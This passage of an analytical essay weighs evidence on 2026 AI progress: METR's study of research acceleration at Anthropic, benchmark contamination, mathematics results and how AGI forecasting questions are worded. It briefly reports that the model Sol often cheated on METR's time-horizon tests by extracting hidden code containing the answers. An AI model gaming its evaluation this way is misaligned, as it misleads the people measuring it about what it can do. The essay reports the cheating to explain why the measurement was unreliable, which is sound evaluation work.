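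OpenAI thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. It argues by analogy with the sudden arrival of those results in mathematics. Deep learning also has a long history of simple ideas that everyone missed for years. The analogy is weakest at the third step of the loop, because a new training method has to be tested by experiment, while a proof only has to be checked. OpenAI acknowledges that its field depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

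### What algorithmic progress does and does not imply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models' capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of algorithmic progress. He cites his own company's data. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' proposal"), a Chinese news report on his post.

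This supports one premise of the loop, that better methods can greatly improve models without much larger training runs. It doesn't show who found the methods or how many chips they used to find them. People made most of these discoveries before AI could do much research, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

His data also show how much pretraining loss leaves out. These are the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

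| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores well below o3. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards successful answers, which can raise capability without changing the loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov finds that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the capability of the best such models. A system that could only lower the loss would therefore miss a large part of what makes models useful.

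### Whether AI caused the speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the cause comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty.

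Outsiders can't check that share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, that its measure favours tasks that are easy to verify, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, offers a rival explanation. The acceleration of 2024, which came with reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same kind of training later. The explanation fits the start of the acceleration well, and METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role at that point. Whether it also explains the pace of October 2026 is less clear.

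If reinforcement learning is the cause, the gains may also be narrower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the earlier speed-up did not appear in one of four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their recent training at that kind of work.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, it would be compatible with a pace that only doubled. In the bottleneck formula with σ at 0.5, 12 times the research labour and the same computing power give 1.85 times the output. The match is this close only by luck,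 because the 12 is a rough figure, but if chips were scarce, one would expect a large gap between individual and company-wide gains.

### Whether AI research is a narrow skill

AI research is one occupation made up of many tasks. A researcher has to read papers, plan a series of experiments, decide which ideas deserve scarce chips, and write up the results so that colleagues can use them. The same was true of Karnofsky's AI scientist. The speedrun is about as narrow as AI research gets, with a fixed goal and a single score, yet contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Much of the skill is therefore in judging what to try next.

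Skill at AI research also includes learning from failures. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, and reported little sign that they improved with experience. An AI system doing research with that weakness would need a person to stop it from repeating its mistakes.

A truly narrow program could still help, for example by trying thousands of small variations of the training code and keeping whatever lowers the loss, while people do the rest of the research. But the systems that speed up research at Anthropic and OpenAI are general language models, so the 2026 evidence of AI improving AI research doesn't show that a narrow system could run the whole research loop without people.

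### Factories and clinical trials

Even a fast loop would produce only software. In the same issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI summarises an argument by its researchers Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho, who object to predictions that automated AI research will soon bring nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft. They say such predictions often rest entirely on better AI models, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. They want forecasters to state what they assume the AI can do and then work through the engineering. For example, even if a model could design a drug in an afternoon, a trial that follows patients for 16 weeks would still take at least that long.

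Effects that need only software could come much sooner. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious security flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Finding those flaws didn't require building a factory. The loop of AI improving AI, however, would eventually have to wait for new chip factories to be built, unless software efficiency kept rising fast enough on existing chips.

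## What evidence would show progress, and how forecasts define it

AI models may keep scoring higher on benchmarks because they are getting more general (the deep reading) or because developers are training them on more kinds of work (the contingent reading). A result is evidence of growing generality only if it is more likely under the deep reading than under the contingent one. Forecasters of AGI face a related problem because they have to say in advance which results would count.

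### Weighing a result

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × P(result if generality is growing) / P(result if only training coverage is widening)

Suppose someone considers the two explanations equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1. A result with a probability of 0.9 under both doesn't change the odds, and neither does a surprising result with a probability of 0.01 under both. A result with a probability of 0.8 if generality is growing and 0.2 under the other explanation multiplies the odds by four, so the chance that generality is growing rises from 50% to 80%. Someone who started at 20% would end at 50%.

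Failing a test also changes the odds. If the model fails that last test, they fall to a quarter of what they were. On an easy task, the probabilities of success might be 0.99 and 0.8, so passing multiplies the odds by only 1.24, but failing divides them by 20. Strong models' mistakes on easy tasks, such as the impossible chess positions, can therefore be more informative than their successes.

When two results each multiply the odds by four, together they multiply the odds by 16 only if the results are independent. Gains on ten coding benchmarks after the same training run are not independent, so they count as closer to one result than to ten.

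Many benchmark gains have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning they are about as likely to come from practice on similar tasks as from a more general ability. The rise in the best SWE-bench Pro score from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months is an example. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* describes how OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or the exact problem wording for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in July, at the end of those eight months, because about 30% of the tasks were faulty.

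### Transfer between fields

The cleanest test is to train a model in one field and see whether it improves in another. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues trained small language models with and without code in their training data. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%, far less than the twelvefold improvement on code itself.

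In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested whether getting better at mathematics improves a model's other abilities. They examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often weakened its general abilities, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, led to gains that carried over to other fields.

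So transfer depends on the training method, and leading developers now rely heavily on the method that transferred better. But both studies used models much weaker than today's, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a leading model because they can't remove one field from its training.

### Unusual private tests

Developers can't easily prepare a model for a test they don't know about. They can't see the private games of ARC-AGI-3, but they do know the format. Individual users can invent stranger tests. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten predictions about games, logistics, video and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. One of the easier tasks is to play Pokémon or a similarly difficult video game as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special training.

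A writer at Epoch AI did something similar with parts of their own job. One task was to rebuild the interactive web page of a complex economic model. Claude Code produced a page that ran but had too many errors and missing parts to be usable. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first attempt by the end of 2026, and 50% by late 2027. Recording a probability beforehand makes it harder to reinterpret the result. But a handful of tasks judged by one person can't support a precise conclusion, and a published task is no longer private.

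Unusual results are weaker evidence when the developer selects them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 at transcribing printed string quartets, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Few people would expect a company to train for this task, but OpenAI chose which results to publish, and outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

Within one field, testing models on new problems of a familiar kind can separate skill from exposure to the problems in training. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%. OpenAI worried that the models had seen the older flaws in training, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Sol scored 5.5% on it and Astra 39.0%. Some of the drop may be because the new flaws are harder, but Astra's 39.0% is better evidence of skill than its 100%.

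### Learning after deployment

If models are improving only because their training covers more tasks, a model should have most of its skills on the day of its release and gain few from doing a job. Lasting improvement on the job would therefore be evidence that generality is growing. To test this, researchers could have a system work in an office for a month, then give it new cases that depend on what it should have learned there. A fresh copy with the same files would do the same cases. Any lead over the fresh copy would come from experience, since both systems would have the files.

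Hardly anyone publishes results of this kind. Mineault and colleagues class lifelong learning among the abilities that AI researchers have rarely explored. They found that such abilities were substantially underrepresented in the benchmarks companies published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's board-game test is one of the few exceptions. Models improved little with experience in that test, which is some evidence against growing generality.

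In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes through a long job and search its earlier work, so it can recall why a repair failed. This is ambiguous evidence of progress, because Astra would probably recall the failure whether it had learned from it or only looked it up. It would be stronger evidence of learning if the failure made Astra better at a different kind of repair.

### Answers that no program can check

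Developers can most easily train models on tasks that a program can grade. Progress on other tasks is therefore less likely to come only from training on those tasks, although companies also train models on human ratings.

Automatic marking can also mislead testers. When METR measured Sol's time horizon, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. Notes from the Circus reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

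First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics, relies on experts to judge the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the problems call for complete arguments in specialised areas, which are hard to mark without expert review. For a second round, 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade the answers. Carolyn Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that four AI systems together received passing grades on seven of the ten problems. Each system may have solved fewer than seven.

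The Remote Labor Index is a better example because people judge the freelance work, whereas a program can check even this proof once someone has translated it into formal code. The index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore stronger evidence of generality than most benchmark gains, though companies can train on similar projects.

### The mathematics of 2026 as a test case

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, at least once in ten attempts. Astra scored 97.6% in September, but on a revised version, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on that version later that month, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

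OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives some reason to think that the funding or access didn't explain OpenAI's early results. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch AI had withheld and only three of the other 28.

Results on open problems are more impressive, because no model could have seen the answers. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says one model produced them, mostly from a single prompt, using an average of three hours of computing per solution. The problems included 90 of the top 500 in one ranking of open problems. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture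 about prime numbers. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

These results are strong evidence that the models' ability extends across mathematics. The 372 problems range from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The models also didn't rely mainly on counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to djbinder.

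OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. In August, the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that an earlier set of successes represented at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company tried. OpenAI hasn't published the failures, so outsiders can't tell whether they are concentrated in a few fields. METR (2026) suggests counting solutions to problems on lists that existed beforehand, such as Hilbert's. This measure is crude, but it prevents anyone from choosing the problems after seeing the answers.

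The evidence for breadth beyond mathematics is much weaker, because wider training coverage could explain the same successes. Mathematics has a large written record, and developers can automatically reward a model for each correct answer or proof. The Riemann proof surprised forecasters, who a week earlier had expected it in 2035, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. But their surprise doesn't show whether the proof came from broader capability or wider training coverage.

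Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including AI research. This could happen without AI becoming more general, since developers might repeat the same training in each testable field, but the consequences could still be very large. The argument is weaker for sciences that depend on experiments. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes the results in physics as mixed and predicts that fields that rely less on deduction will resist AI longer.

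OpenAI's own figures for two successive models show how uneven progress can be:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Points on different tests aren't comparable, but the contrast between the first two rows and the last three would be expected if much of the improvement was specific to certain kinds of work. A model that is better at mathematics also doesn't necessarily know more about other subjects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, lower than Astra, but it scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with Astra's 57.2%.

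### How wording moves a forecast

In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when two milestones would be reached. "High-level machine intelligence" meant unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

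These dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Different researchers answered the two questions. Before answering, the group asked about occupations considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and this may have made full automation seem further away. A headline about when researchers expect AI to match people could differ by 69 years depending on which question it is based on.

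The Forecasting Research Institute, which polled experts and experienced forecasters in April and May 2026, used another milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The word "every" makes this milestone much harder to reach than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", because a single occupation in which AI falls short would delay it.

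Those dates are also conditional on the milestone being reached this century. If a forecaster gives that an 80% chance, a conditional median of 2050 means a 40% chance by 2050, so the forecaster's overall median is later.

### What Metaculus would count as AGI

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a widely quoted question about the first "general AI system". A copy of it on a prediction market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets out the criteria. A single system must:

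1. pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it;
2. assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware;
3. score at least 75% on every subject in a large multiple-choice test, and 90% on average;
4. solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The last two criteria rely on published benchmarks, so a pass would be weak evidence of generality. An AI that could do all office work would fail the model car test if it couldn't control a robot well enough, but a company could train a robot just to assemble such kits. None of the criteria requires a system to retain what it learns.

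The question can also resolve through a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or through a vote by the question's author and two experts. Greg Brockman's remarks in September wouldn't qualify, since he named no criteria. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence has been achieved?* goes further by asking only about an official announcement, so a forecast on it depends at least as much on politics as on AI.

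In a snapshot from the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In early 2025 the median had been April 2030, according to an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The median moved seven months later during a period of very rapid progress, perhaps because much of that progress had little to do with robots or Turing tests.

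Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, with a median of September 2027 in the same snapshot. Its four conditions are a less demanding Turing test, a common-sense language test, the mathematics section of the SAT and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports the researcher Ethan Mollick's claim that AI had met all but the Atari condition by February. But he credited three different models, and the question requires one model to meet all four conditions. The question also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that models trained on much of the web have very probably exceeded. It could therefore stay open for reasons unrelated to ability.

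### The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a different standard in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- Four are tasks one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
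- Two require expert ability: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into formal code.

A system that did everything in the first two groups would score six and lose. To win, it would also have to do at least two tasks from the last group, which hardly any person could manage. The bet is therefore a poor test of whether AI matches an ordinary adult, although Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a practical version of the "well-educated adult" definition. Success would be strong evidence of both breadth and exceptional performance, but failure wouldn't show that AI lacks human breadth.

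The proof task now looks the closest of the last four to being met. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra formalised all ten of its own arguments. The bet requires 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, so this result doesn't settle it. The prizes for writing are harder to judge because experts disagree about what deserves them.

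The bet handles several practical problems well. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but the terms allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel that both men accept decides the outcome, and it can count a task as feasible even if no company has attempted it. Brundage stakes $20,000 against $2,000. As an ordinary wager, that would make sense only for someone at least 91% confident of winning. Forecasters gave him a 17% chance in an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

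### Writing a question that can be resolved

These cases suggest some rules for anyone who writes a forecasting question about general AI:

- Require one system, and say which tools, human help and costs are allowed.
- Fix the method for choosing tasks in advance, but choose the tasks themselves after the system's release.
- State how many tasks or occupations the system may fail. "Every" and "most" can be decades apart.
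- Name the people the system has to match, and how reliably it has to match them.
- Avoid conditions that only the developer can check, such as what the training data contained.
- Say who judges, and what happens if nobody runs the test.
- Ask about effects and official declarations separately.

The economist Basil Halperin uses real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to measure AI's economic effects. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected economic growth should raise these rates by roughly a point. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes part of the rise to spending on AI infrastructure. But he also cites a study in which long-term US government bond yields fell on average around major model releases. This measure doesn't require a definition of AGI, but it can't show whether an AI system is general, because a narrow system that raised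 growth would have the same effect on rates.

One question about ability that follows the rules could be whether, by the end of 2028, a single commercially available system can do acceptable work in at least 45 of 50 computer-based occupations. The organisers would draw the occupations at random after the system's release and commission 20 new tasks in each. Three professionals per occupation would judge the work without knowing who did it, and the system would pass an occupation if they accepted its work on at least 18 of the 20 tasks. The system would get no human help and could cost no more than a professional's fee. If nobody paid for the test, the question would be void.
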